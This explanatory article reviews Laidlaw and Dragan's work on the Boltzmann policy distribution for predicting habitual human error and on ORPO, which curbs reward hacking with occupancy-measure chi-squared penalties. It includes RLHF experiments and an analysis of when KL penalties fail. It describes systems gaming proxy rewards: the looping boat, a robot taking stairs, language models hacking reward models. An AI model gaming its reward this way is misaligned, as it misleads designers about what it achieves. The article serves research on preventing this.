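# Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan on modelling human behaviour and preventing reward hacking

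## The two research problems and the concepts they use

Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan are computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. Two of their joint papers address related problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. One paper is about predicting the behaviour of people who keep making the same mistake. The other is about reward hacking, where a system does well on the measure its designers gave it but badly on what they wanted.

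The first problem is predicting what people will do. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a person who walks to work each day by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days running. Most of us would bet on A for the fifth day. The standard model of human choice, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person follows a course of action with probability proportional to its exponentiated payoff. It still gives B the highest probability, because it treats each departure from the best choice as an independent error. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people err consistently, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited capacity to compute. A model trained to copy recorded behaviour picks up such habits, but it needs a lot of recordings and may not carry over to another setting. They propose the Boltzmann policy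 distribution (BPD), which assigns probabilities to whole ways of behaving rather than to single trips.

Reward hacking arises because designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they optimise a stand-in. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests for working code. In the best-known case, a boat trained to play a racing game collected points by repeatedly crashing into a wall and never finished its laps. Laidlaw (2025) opens a short talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, with that boat and remarks that people know reward hacking when they see it but find it hard to define. A definition has to say what makes a stand-in reasonable to begin with, because optimising a measure unrelated to the goal would also produce bad results, and few would call that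 hacking. It also has to say how bad the outcome must be, since almost any stand-in leads to an imperfect one.

### The authors and the papers

Laidlaw and Dragan both gave Berkeley as their affiliation on *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, a May 2026 preprint by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues. Dragan came to the subject from robotics. According to *Our People*, the staff page of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Dragan is an associate professor there and founded the InterACT Lab, which develops algorithms for robots that work with and around people. *Anca Dragan*, an undated profile from the research organisation FAR.AI, also lists Dragan as Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. ML Anthology's page *Laidlaw, Cassidy* lists several papers by Laidlaw with Dragan and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell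 on why deep reinforcement learning succeeds where it does.

The BPD paper appeared at ICLR 2022. The reward hacking paper took longer to reach its final form. A first version, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2023), *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, went to two ICML workshops. It already contained the central proposal, which is to keep a system's behaviour close to trusted behaviour by comparing the situations each leads to, not just the actions chosen. It also included a training algorithm, ORPO, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested in a simple gridworld and a simulation of autonomous vehicles. In March 2024 they posted a longer preprint under the same title, adding simulations of insulin dosing and pandemic policy.

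The ICLR 2025 version, retitled *Correlated Proxies*, changes the theory in two places. In the 2024 preprint, a system counted as hacking if it did better than the trusted behaviour on the specified reward but worse on the true one. To define a reasonable proxy, *Correlated Proxies* also requires the specified reward to correlate with the true reward across the situations that the trusted behaviour produces. The second change is to the penalty for straying from the trusted behaviour. The preprint's experiments used KL divergence, while *Correlated Proxies* argues for chi-squared divergence. The 2025 version also adds a language-model experiment.

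### A robot in a corridor

Both papers describe behaviour with the same few terms, which a toy example can define. A robot starts in the first of four cells in a corridor. The third cell is a loading bay, where the designer wants the robot to wait. The fourth is a stairwell, and the robot cannot get out if it falls in.

The robot's *state* is the cell it occupies. At each step the robot picks an *action*, here "forward" or "stay", and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the probabilities for a given state are the policy's *action distribution* in that state. The *reward* is a number attached to each step. Suppose the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, is 1 for every step in the loading bay and 0 elsewhere.

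Later rewards count for less. A *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The *return* of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the expected reward at step t. A robot that goes straight to the bay and stays there earns nothing at steps 0 and 1 and then 1 at every step, so its return is 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which comes to 8.1.

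There is another way to get that number. Instead of following the robot through time, add up how much of its time it spends in each cell, with the same discount on later steps. The result is the *occupancy measure*:

μ(s) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s) + γP₁(s) + γ²P₂(s) + …]

where Pₜ(s) is the probability that the robot is in state s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. For the robot that waits in the bay they are 0.10 in the first cell, 0.09 in the second and 0.81 in the third.

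The expected reward at step t is the reward of each state times the probability of being there. Multiply by γᵗ, add over all steps, and collect the terms that belong to each state. What multiplies the reward of state s is then exactly the bracket in the formula for μ(s). So

(1 − γ) × J = the sum over states of μ(s) × R(s)

and the right-hand side is the average reward under the occupancy measure. In the corridor it is 0.81 × 1, and dividing by 0.1 gives back 8.1. Some papers put the factor 1 − γ into the definition of return, so that return and average reward are the same number. The BPD paper leaves it out. With a fixed discount the choice changes the scale and never the ranking of policies.

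When the reward depends on the action as well as the state, the same argument works with shares of time for each state-action pair.

This identity matters for reward hacking because the occupancy measure does not depend on the reward function. If two policies spend nearly the same share of time in every state, their average rewards are nearly equal under any reward function of the state with a moderate range of values, including one that nobody has written down.

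Now the designer uses a faulty measure of success. The specified reward, or *proxy reward*, is the robot's distance from the start, which is 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four cells. This measure is sensible for a robot that stops at the bay, because distance and success rise together. The table compares three policies that all go forward in the first two cells and differ only in the third.

| Action in the third cell | Share of time in bay | Share of time in stairwell | Proxy return | True return |
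|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.81 | 0 | 17.1 | 8.1 |
| Forward with probability 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 19.6 | 5.6 |
| Always forward | 0.08 | 0.73 | 24.4 | 0.8 |

The policy with the highest proxy return goes straight down the stairs, which is a small example of reward hacking. The middle policy has almost the same action probabilities as the first, identical in two cells and 95% the same in the third. Yet it spends a quarter of its discounted time in the stairwell, because the small chance of a fatal move recurs at every step. Some actions have a disproportionate effect on where an agent ends up, which is the reason Laidlaw and colleagues gave in 2023 for comparing occupancy measures instead of action distributions.

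### Two ways to measure a difference

Here, *base policy* means the trusted policy, which is called the "safe policy" in the 2024 preprint and the "reference policy" in the 2025 paper. Keeping a new policy close to it requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Both candidate measures start from the ratio P/Q, where P is the probability of an outcome under the new policy and Q is its probability under the base policy.

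*KL divergence* is the average logarithm of that ratio, with the average taken under P:

KL(P‖Q) = sum of P × ln(P/Q)

*Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

χ²(P‖Q) = sum of P × (P/Q), minus 1

Both divergences are zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in the stairwell and 99% elsewhere, and the new policy spends half its time in each. The ratios of the new policy's time to the base policy's are 50 and about 0.505. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 50 + 0.5 × ln 0.505, or about 1.61. The chi-squared divergence is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.505 − 1, or about 24.25.

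A designer can scale either penalty, so how the two grow matters more than the gap between 1.61 and 24.25. If the stairwell is ten times rarer under the base policy, at 0.1%, and the new policy stays the same, KL rises to 2.76 and chi-squared rises to about 249. The logarithm in KL compresses large ratios, so a KL penalty stays comparatively small when the new policy makes a very rare outcome common. If the base policy never enters the stairwell, both measures are infinite when the new policy spends any time there.

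KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first example changes it from 1.61 to 0.64. The penalties discussed here put the new policy first, so the divergence is large when the new policy often does what the base policy rarely does.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most familiar use of such a penalty is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. It starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. People see pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which one people will pick. In the usual formula, an answer that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model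 to produce answers with high scores. In the terms of the corridor, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward model supplies a proxy reward. Because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, its scores become less reliable as the language model moves away from them. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from, which serves as the base policy. Laidlaw grants that this penalty, which compares action distributions, "seems to work okay", but argues that chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures should work better.

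### What connects the problems

Programs often learn proxy rewards from human behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's actions and infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing. In RLHF, it learns from people's choices between two answers. Both methods need a model of how people's choices relate to what they want, and a mistake in that model can make the learned reward wrong.

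The walker example changes if the program must infer what the walker values. Under Boltzmann rationality, four trips by route A are four separate pieces of evidence that A is worth more than it looks, perhaps because the walker likes the view. A program that allowed for habit would treat the four trips as closer to one repeated decision, and would leave open the possibility that the walker would rather get to work sooner. A driverless taxi built on the first inference would take its passenger the long way round and score well by its own measure, even if the passenger would rather arrive sooner.

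The usual RLHF formula can have the same problem. It is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two options, so it also treats errors as independent. Raters' random errors tend to average out over many comparisons. But if raters consistently prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and more comparisons only reinforce this.

This is a persuasive reason to study the two problems together, but neither paper tests it. In their main experiments with the BPD, Laidlaw and Dragan assume that the person's reward is already known. They note that one could run the BPD in reverse to infer rewards from behaviour, and are "hopeful" that the results would be more accurate than with the Boltzmann model. The reward hacking paper takes the proxy as given and studies how to optimise it safely, whatever the source of its faults. The link is also only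 partial. The boat's points, for example, were not inferred from watching people race, so a better model of human error would not have improved them.

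## A model of people who make consistent mistakes

Boltzmann rationality puts a probability on each trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions:

p(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × discounted sum of its rewards)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The number β sets how closely the person follows the reward. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best one approaches 1. In the walk-to-work example, Laidlaw and Dragan give routes A, B and C rewards of 4, 5 and 1. With β = 1, the person chooses route B with probability e⁵/(e⁴ + e⁵ + e¹), or 72%, and route A with probability 27%.

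If the reward is known, those percentages stay the same whatever the walker does, even after four trips by route A. A person who fits the formula behaves exactly like someone following one particular random policy, the maximum-entropy policy. The probability of a history is therefore the probability of the starting state multiplied, for each step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The probability of the next action is the probability of the history with that action added, divided by the probability of the history without it. Everything cancels except the policy's probability of that action in the current state.

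The BPD applies the same exponential to policies:

p(policy) ∝ exp(β × J(policy))

where J is the policy's expected return. The person holds one policy and keeps to it, so each action is a clue to which policy it is. Bayes' rule gives the update:

p(policy | actions so far) ∝ p(policy) × the probability that the policy gives to those actions

The forecast for the next action is the average of all the policies' forecasts, weighted by these updated probabilities.

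Suppose there are only two candidate policies. "Mostly A" takes route A 90% of the time and route B otherwise, and "mostly B" does the reverse. If the expected return of "mostly B" is higher by 1 and β = 1, then "mostly B" is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as "mostly A" before any observation.

| Days of route A observed | Probability of "mostly A" | Predicted chance of A tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
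| 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4 | over 0.999 | 0.90 |

One trip reverses the forecast because a "mostly B" walker would be very unlikely to make it. The forecast levels off at 0.90 because even the "mostly A" walker takes B one day in ten. Laidlaw and Dragan allow every mixture of the three routes, and their version predicts A with 73% probability on the fifth day.

### Computing the distribution

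A policy sets the probability of every action in each of a game's thousands of states, so there are too many policies to list and weigh individually. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network that takes the current state and a vector of random numbers, z, and outputs action probabilities. Each value of z defines a different policy.

They train the network to minimise the KL divergence between its distribution over policies and the BPD. Written out, this means maximising

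β × average return + entropy of the distribution over policies

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Without the entropy term, the network could produce the same best policy for every z. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can raise the return, but the entropy is harder to raise because there is no practical way to calculate it for objects with so many dimensions.

Laidlaw and Dragan get round this with a *base distribution*, the distribution of policies before reward is taken into account. The entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence of the network's distribution from the base distribution. That divergence is the average of log(q/p), where q is the density of a policy under the network and p is its density under the base. Neither density can feasibly be computed, but both distributions are easy to sample from, and a classifier can recover the ratio from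 the samples.

The classifier, or *discriminator*, gives each policy a score d. Its training loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) for a policy from the network and log(1 + eᵈ) for a policy from the base, so the network's policies should score high. For any one policy, the expected loss is

q × log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + p × log(1 + eᵈ)

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives q/(1 + eᵈ) = p × eᵈ/(1 + eᵈ), so the best score is the log ratio, d = ln(q/p). If the network produces a policy three times as often as the base does, the best score is ln 3, about 1.1, which means 75% confidence that the sample came from the network. Averaging the scores over the network's policies gives the KL divergence, and the training objective becomes the average of βJ − d. Laidlaw and Dragan later reused this technique in ORPO.

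In practice the discriminator receives only ten state-action pairs from each policy. With more pairs, it could tell the two sources apart too easily and training became unstable. Its score is therefore a log ratio for short samples of behaviour, and only roughly approximates the ratio for whole policies.

The base distribution also assumes that people are consistent. At each state it draws the action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with a parameter α. Low α favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in a given state. If there are six actions and a person has chosen the same one on all n visits to a state, the chance of seeing it again, before accounting for reward, is (n + α)/(n + 6α). At α = 0.2, the value in the main experiments, this chance is 55% after one observation and 81% after four, compared with 29% and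 50% at α = 1.

These draws are independent across states, so in the exact BPD only the reward can link what a person does in one state to what they do in another. For example, someone who starts round an obstacle to the right is likely to keep going right, because turning back wastes time. But people also carry habits between situations that merely look alike. The formula has no term for this, although the neural network may produce some of this effect by treating similar states similarly.

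Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods of prediction, neither of which needs recordings of people. The first, variational inference, searches for the values of z that best explain the person's actions so far, and describes the remaining uncertainty with a separate bell curve for each component of z. It is slow, and it cannot represent a belief with two peaks, such as "goes left or goes right, but not in between". For the second method, which does not infer z, they sampled 50,000 policies from the approximate BPD, ran each for one episode, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next action from everything before it.

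### Predicting players

The first test used simulated people in a gridworld, who carried apples from a tree to a basket around an obstacle. Each person had a usual route for the outward trip and another for the return, and followed them with a "consistency" between 0.5 (a coin flip) and 1 (always). The BPD predicted the most consistent people especially well, as expected, because they had the kind of habit that the model assumes. It also beat Boltzmann rationality at predicting people with a consistency of 0.5. These people had no preferred side but never turned back halfway. The BPD's predictions reflected this, while Boltzmann rationality still gave some probability to a reversal.

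The test on real people used Overcooked, a simplified version of a cooperative video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it to study teamwork between people and AI in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Each cook has six actions: four moves, "stay" and "interact". Laidlaw and Dragan used three of the five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. Coordination Ring is a loop, so they have to agree on a direction. Forced Coordination separates them, so neither can serve a soup alone.

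The measure was cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among six actions scores ln 6, about 1.79. In all three kitchens, neither Boltzmann rationality nor a policy trained to play optimally with a copy of itself did better than random guessing. The BPD with the transformer came close to behaviour cloning, while variational inference did worse.

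This is a good result for a model built without human recordings, but several details of the comparison favour the BPD. Laidlaw and Dragan describe the cloned model as needing vast amounts of data, and it had only six to eight games per kitchen to learn from, each about three minutes long. Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 16 usable games per kitchen and split them between training and testing. With more games, the cloned model might well have outperformed the BPD. It was also given only the current state, whereas the transformer was given the player's whole history. Finally, Carroll and colleagues had discarded very poor games, roughly those in which a pair scored less than one person could alone. The BPD assumes that people are close to optimal, so it would probably have predicted those players badly.

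A bigger complication is that most of the recorded actions were "stay". A model can score well just by predicting that people will stand still, but assuming that someone maximises reward gives little reason to predict that. With those actions removed, Boltzmann rationality predicted better, though still worse than behaviour cloning and the BPD. The pauses therefore partly explain the finding that it is no better than chance. On the remaining actions, the BPD was slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning.

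The pauses also inflated the score of a transformer that Laidlaw and Dragan trained, as a check, on random policies from the base distribution, with no reward. On the full data it did about as well as behaviour cloning and the BPD, largely because it kept predicting "stay". Without the "stay" actions it performed poorly. I would put more weight on these filtered scores than on the headline comparison, because they are better evidence that including the reward helps.

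Cutting z from 1,000 components to 100 made variational inference worse but did not harm the transformer's predictions. Even when Laidlaw and Dragan searched for the values of z that best fitted the human data, the smaller network could not match the transformer trained on its output. They are "not sure why", but suggest that the transformer may generalise well beyond its training data. If so, its score partly reflects that generalisation and is not purely a test of the BPD.

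### Playing alongside a stand-in

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot cooks to work with each model of a person, then paired the robots with a "human proxy" (a policy cloned from held-out recordings) instead of real people. Robots trained with the BPD did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, and approached the results of those trained with a cloned model. In Forced Coordination, they did not outperform the robots trained with a cloned model.

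Robots with memory did about as well as robots without it, even though a robot that remembers its partner's actions ought to benefit most from the BPD, since it can work out the partner's habits and adjust. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory are just harder to train. Another possible reason is that the proxy used in the test is a single policy fitted to many players, which blurs their individual habits. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found that cloned models of this kind covered only a narrow part of the range of human play. The kitchens may matter too. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports distinct styles of play among partners in Forced Coordination but fairly uniform behaviour in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring.

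Real partners also adapt. When Carroll and colleagues tested their robots with 60 real users instead of a proxy, the advantage of robots trained with a human model shrank, partly, they thought, because people learned how to work with the other robots. It is unclear what a similar study with the BPD would find.

All these tests gave the model the true reward, so the hoped-for gain in inferring rewards remains untested. Laidlaw and Dragan's argument for it is that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone. In the example of the two-policy walker, suppose a program knows that the gap between the routes is 1 but not which route is better. Under Boltzmann rationality, four trips by A favour "A is better" by e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Under the two-policy model the odds are only 2.7 to 1, because one habit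 explains all four trips. This more cautious inference is safer if the walker is making a mistake, but it slows learning if the walker really does prefer A. To find out which is true, the program would have to watch the same person in other situations.

### Later models of human error

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, also models consistent error, but does so by letting β vary from state to state, so that a person can be reliable in familiar situations and erratic in difficult ones. The model can represent where people go wrong, but not the direction of their errors. A low β on the walk to work would spread the forecast over all three routes, not shift it towards A. Lerner wrote the paper for a course taught by Dragan and Laidlaw and planned to compare the model with the BPD on Overcooked data, but did not manage to run the experiment.

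Yu and colleagues treat a consistent deviation as a hidden preference. They would model a cook who uses only tomatoes, though onion soup is quicker to make, as maximising a hidden reward for handling tomatoes. They prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward can account for it. They then train a robot to cooperate with generated partners that have random hidden rewards. In one kitchen, paired with a scripted partner who only added tomatoes, this robot averaged 278 points, while the best of three rival methods averaged 23. The rivals had practised only with partners who pursued the game's own score. The BPD could have a similar weakness, because a policy's probability falls exponentially with the points it gives up, and Laidlaw and Dragan set β at 10. Yu and colleagues also tested their robot with 60 people, who preferred it by a clear margin. They cite the BPD but do not compare their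 method with it.

Dragan's group tried a simpler way to use the idea that people are closer to optimal than to random. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) train a network to play well and then fine-tune it on human recordings, so the scarce data goes into learning how people differ from good play. This loses the BPD's main advantage, which is that it needs no recordings, but a single model can cover kitchens it wasn't trained on.

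Laidlaw and Dragan also used recordings to model people in a much larger environment. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft. This is an *assistance game*, in which the assistant and the person share a reward that only the person knows. Here the reward is defined by the design of the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. The assistant learns to predict both the design and the person's next action, and uses those predictions to plan ahead.

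The team compared eight human models, not including the BPD. Two were trained on the reward, without human data. One used PPO in a way that approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used the game-playing algorithm AlphaZero. Three were cloned from subsets of 18 recorded sessions with five people. The last three used piKL, a method that searches for high-reward actions while staying close to a cloned policy. The table shows both reward-only models, the best cloned model and the best piKL model.

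| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-only models predict people badly and build far too fast. The cloned model predicts best but falls behind as its small errors accumulate. The piKL model is slightly less accurate but builds at a realistic pace, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it to train their final assistant. In a study with 16 people, participants rated that assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper got 1.7, and an expert human got 4.0.

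These results support the BPD's premise better than its method. Removing the cloned model's memory raised its cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.13, so people's past actions helped predict their next ones. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a model with memory can implicitly represent a mixture of different people's policies, which is close to what the BPD's transformer does. Unlike the BPD's, this mixture comes from recordings, and 18 sessions were enough to make it useful.

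More recent work has not settled whether the BPD is the best way to represent consistent error. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has a similar structure, with one Boltzmann distribution over a person's strategy and a second over how well they carry it out, so that one poor choice of strategy can explain a series of odd actions. Boltzmann rationality itself remains in use, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives a new derivation of it from axioms about consistent choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what is good for them, and notes that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning. Neither is the BPD, which revises its estimate of a person's policy but assumes that the policy stays fixed. A walker who discovers on the fifth day that B is quicker would look like someone who had departed from habit.

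## The training algorithm, its experiments and RLHF practice

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) is the training algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues propose in *Correlated Proxies* for preventing reward hacking. It tries to maximise

proxy return − λ × √χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their main theoretical result, Theorem 5.1, applies when the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Under its conditions, a policy that beats the base policy on this objective also beats it on true reward, provided λ is large enough.

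Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but a divergence belongs to the policy as a whole. Taking the gradient solves this. It gives each state-action pair a penalty that grows with how much more often the new policy visits it than the base policy does. ORPO then repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train a discriminator to tell their state-action pairs apart, so that its output d estimates the logarithm of the probability ratio.
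3. Estimate χ² as the average of eᵈ − 1 over the current policy's samples.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × (eᵈ − 1) from the proxy reward at each of the current policy's steps.
5. Update the policy with PPO on these adjusted rewards.

In the corridor example, the base policy spends 1% of its time in the stairwell and the new policy spends half. The penalty for each step in the stairwell is then about 10λ, while the KL version of ORPO subtracts λ × d, which is 3.9λ. If the base policy spends only 0.1% of its time there, the penalties rise to 32λ and 6.2λ respectively.

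Because the chi-squared version exponentiates d, a modest error in the discriminator can produce an enormous penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clip the penalty to a fixed range, and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ². Without clipping, training crashed with numerical errors, but making the range ten times wider or narrower had little effect on the results. Theorem 5.1 excludes policies that visit states the base policy never reaches, but the clipped penalty for visiting those states is finite, so a large enough proxy reward could outweigh it.

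### Four control environments

| Environment | True reward | Fault in the proxy | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: cars merging onto a highway | Short commutes | Rewards average speed instead | Clone of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic: setting lockdown levels | Health, economic and political outcomes | Leaves out some political costs | Clone of hand-written and real government strategies |
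| Glucose: dosing insulin | Low health risk for the patient | Puts the cost of insulin first | Clone of a standard insulin controller |
| Gridworld: watering tomatoes | Number of tomatoes watered | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered | Policy trained on the true reward, plus 10% random actions |

Laidlaw and colleagues penalised differences in actions, states or state-action pairs, using either KL or chi-squared divergence. They tried seven coefficients for each chi-squared penalty and 13 to 14 for each KL penalty, with five random seeds per coefficient. The next table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

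| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
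| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The glucose experiment makes the strongest case for occupancy penalties. A patient's glucose level reflects many past doses, so a policy that gives slightly too little insulin each time can stay close to the base policy's actions and still push the level far outside the healthy range. An action penalty strong enough to prevent this left no room to improve on the base policy. The state-action chi-squared penalty gained 25 points over the base policy, compared with 29 for training on the true reward. Most of that gain came from comparing occupancy measures rather than from the choice of divergence, since KL did almost as well. The choice of divergence mattered more in the gridworld. Chi-squared beat training on the true reward there, so that training evidently hadn't found the best policy.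 The base policy may have helped, since it was itself trained on the true reward.

The results in the other two environments are less convincing. In traffic, action penalties also worked well, achieving about 70% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The state-only chi-squared penalty barely improved on the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, the best occupancy penalty used KL and gained 2 points, compared with 9.6 for training on the true reward.

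Some form of occupancy penalty performed best in all four environments, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. Their theory suggests setting the coefficient λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward, but the designer doesn't know r either. In every environment, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty had λ at one fifth of σ. A designer who fixed that value and the state-action version in advance would have got the best chi-squared result in three environments and roughly matched the base policy in the pandemic simulator. However, four simulators are not much to base a rule on.

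A stronger penalty is not always safer. At λ = σ, which is more than the theory requires at any correlation, the state-action chi-squared penalty scored −113.3 in the glucose simulator, far below the base policy. If the conditions of Theorem 5.1 held, this policy must also have done worse than the base policy on ORPO's own objective, even though training started from the base policy. The likely causes are the discriminator's estimates and the PPO updates. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the least favourable reward that fits an assumed correlation, and report better worst-case returns than ORPO's.

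### The language-model test

The RLHF experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model as the base policy. A reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Without a penalty, training lowered the larger reward model's score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training raised the score to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and to 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the median win rates were 51.5% for KL and 52.8% for chi-squared.

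Those are small differences, and reliability is a better argument for chi-squared. Its five runs had win rates between 52.0% and 54.0%, while one of the five KL runs hacked the reward and won 11.9% of comparisons. Chi-squared was also easier to tune. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine coefficients with each divergence. Five of the chi-squared values, spanning a hundredfold range, improved on the base model's score, compared with two of the KL values.

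The experiment compares only divergences, because occupancy and action penalties are equivalent here. The prompt is the only state and the whole response is a single action, so the occupancy of a prompt-response pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response. Both policies get the same prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels from the ratio of their occupancies. This leaves the ratio of response probabilities, which is what an action penalty uses. Lemma A.6 in the 2025 paper proves the equivalence for KL, chi-squared and the wider family of divergences they belong to. ORPO's discriminator is unnecessary here because a language model's response probabilities are easy to compute.

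### When KL is too weak

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect a KL penalty to fail in some runs. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

Suppose that, with probability 1/M³, the base model produces an answer whose score is inflated by at least M. A new policy that produces such answers with probability 1/M can raise its average score by 1.

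| Inflation M | Base probability | New probability | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10,000 |

As the policy exploits rarer and larger errors, the KL penalty for the same gain falls, while the chi-squared penalty rises. But if the base probability were 1/M^1.5, the proxy reward would have infinite variance and the chi-squared penalty would fall too. Theorem 5.1 excludes this case by assuming a finite σ.

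The main reply to Kwa and colleagues' warning comes from their own measurements of existing reward models, which were consistent with light-tailed errors, for which a KL penalty can work. Pass-or-fail rewards are bounded, so they cannot have heavy tails. But other evidence suggests that a KL penalty can fail for more ordinary reasons than heavy tails. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against another language model's judgements, with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the trained models hacked the reward to a similar degree at every weight.

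*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers the explanation that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The same is true of a chi-squared penalty, which penalises an unfamiliar good answer as heavily as an unfamiliar bad one.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, had already proposed penalising chi-squared divergence when training language models. They worked on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. In DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and base probabilities of an answer serves as the reward. Huang and colleagues add the ratio itself to that logarithm, a one-line change equivalent to penalising chi-squared divergence as well as KL. They prove that their method is robust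 to over-optimisation when the preference data cover the answers of one good policy, rather than those of every policy that training might consider. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the closest work to their own, and note that it is mainly theoretical and restricted to preference data.

Researchers have since extended the idea. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) includes a variant with the same combination of KL and chi-squared divergence, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses the wider family of f-divergences.

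### Whether the penalties differ for agents

Laidlaw and colleagues predict that action and occupancy penalties will differ once developers train language models as agents that hold long conversations and use tools. Their Lemma A.7 shows that, for a model that writes one token at a time, the two KL penalties are equal if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Tools can make the environment non-deterministic, because a web search can return different results on different days. But the two KL penalties are equal even then if the state is the whole transcript, including everything the tools returned.

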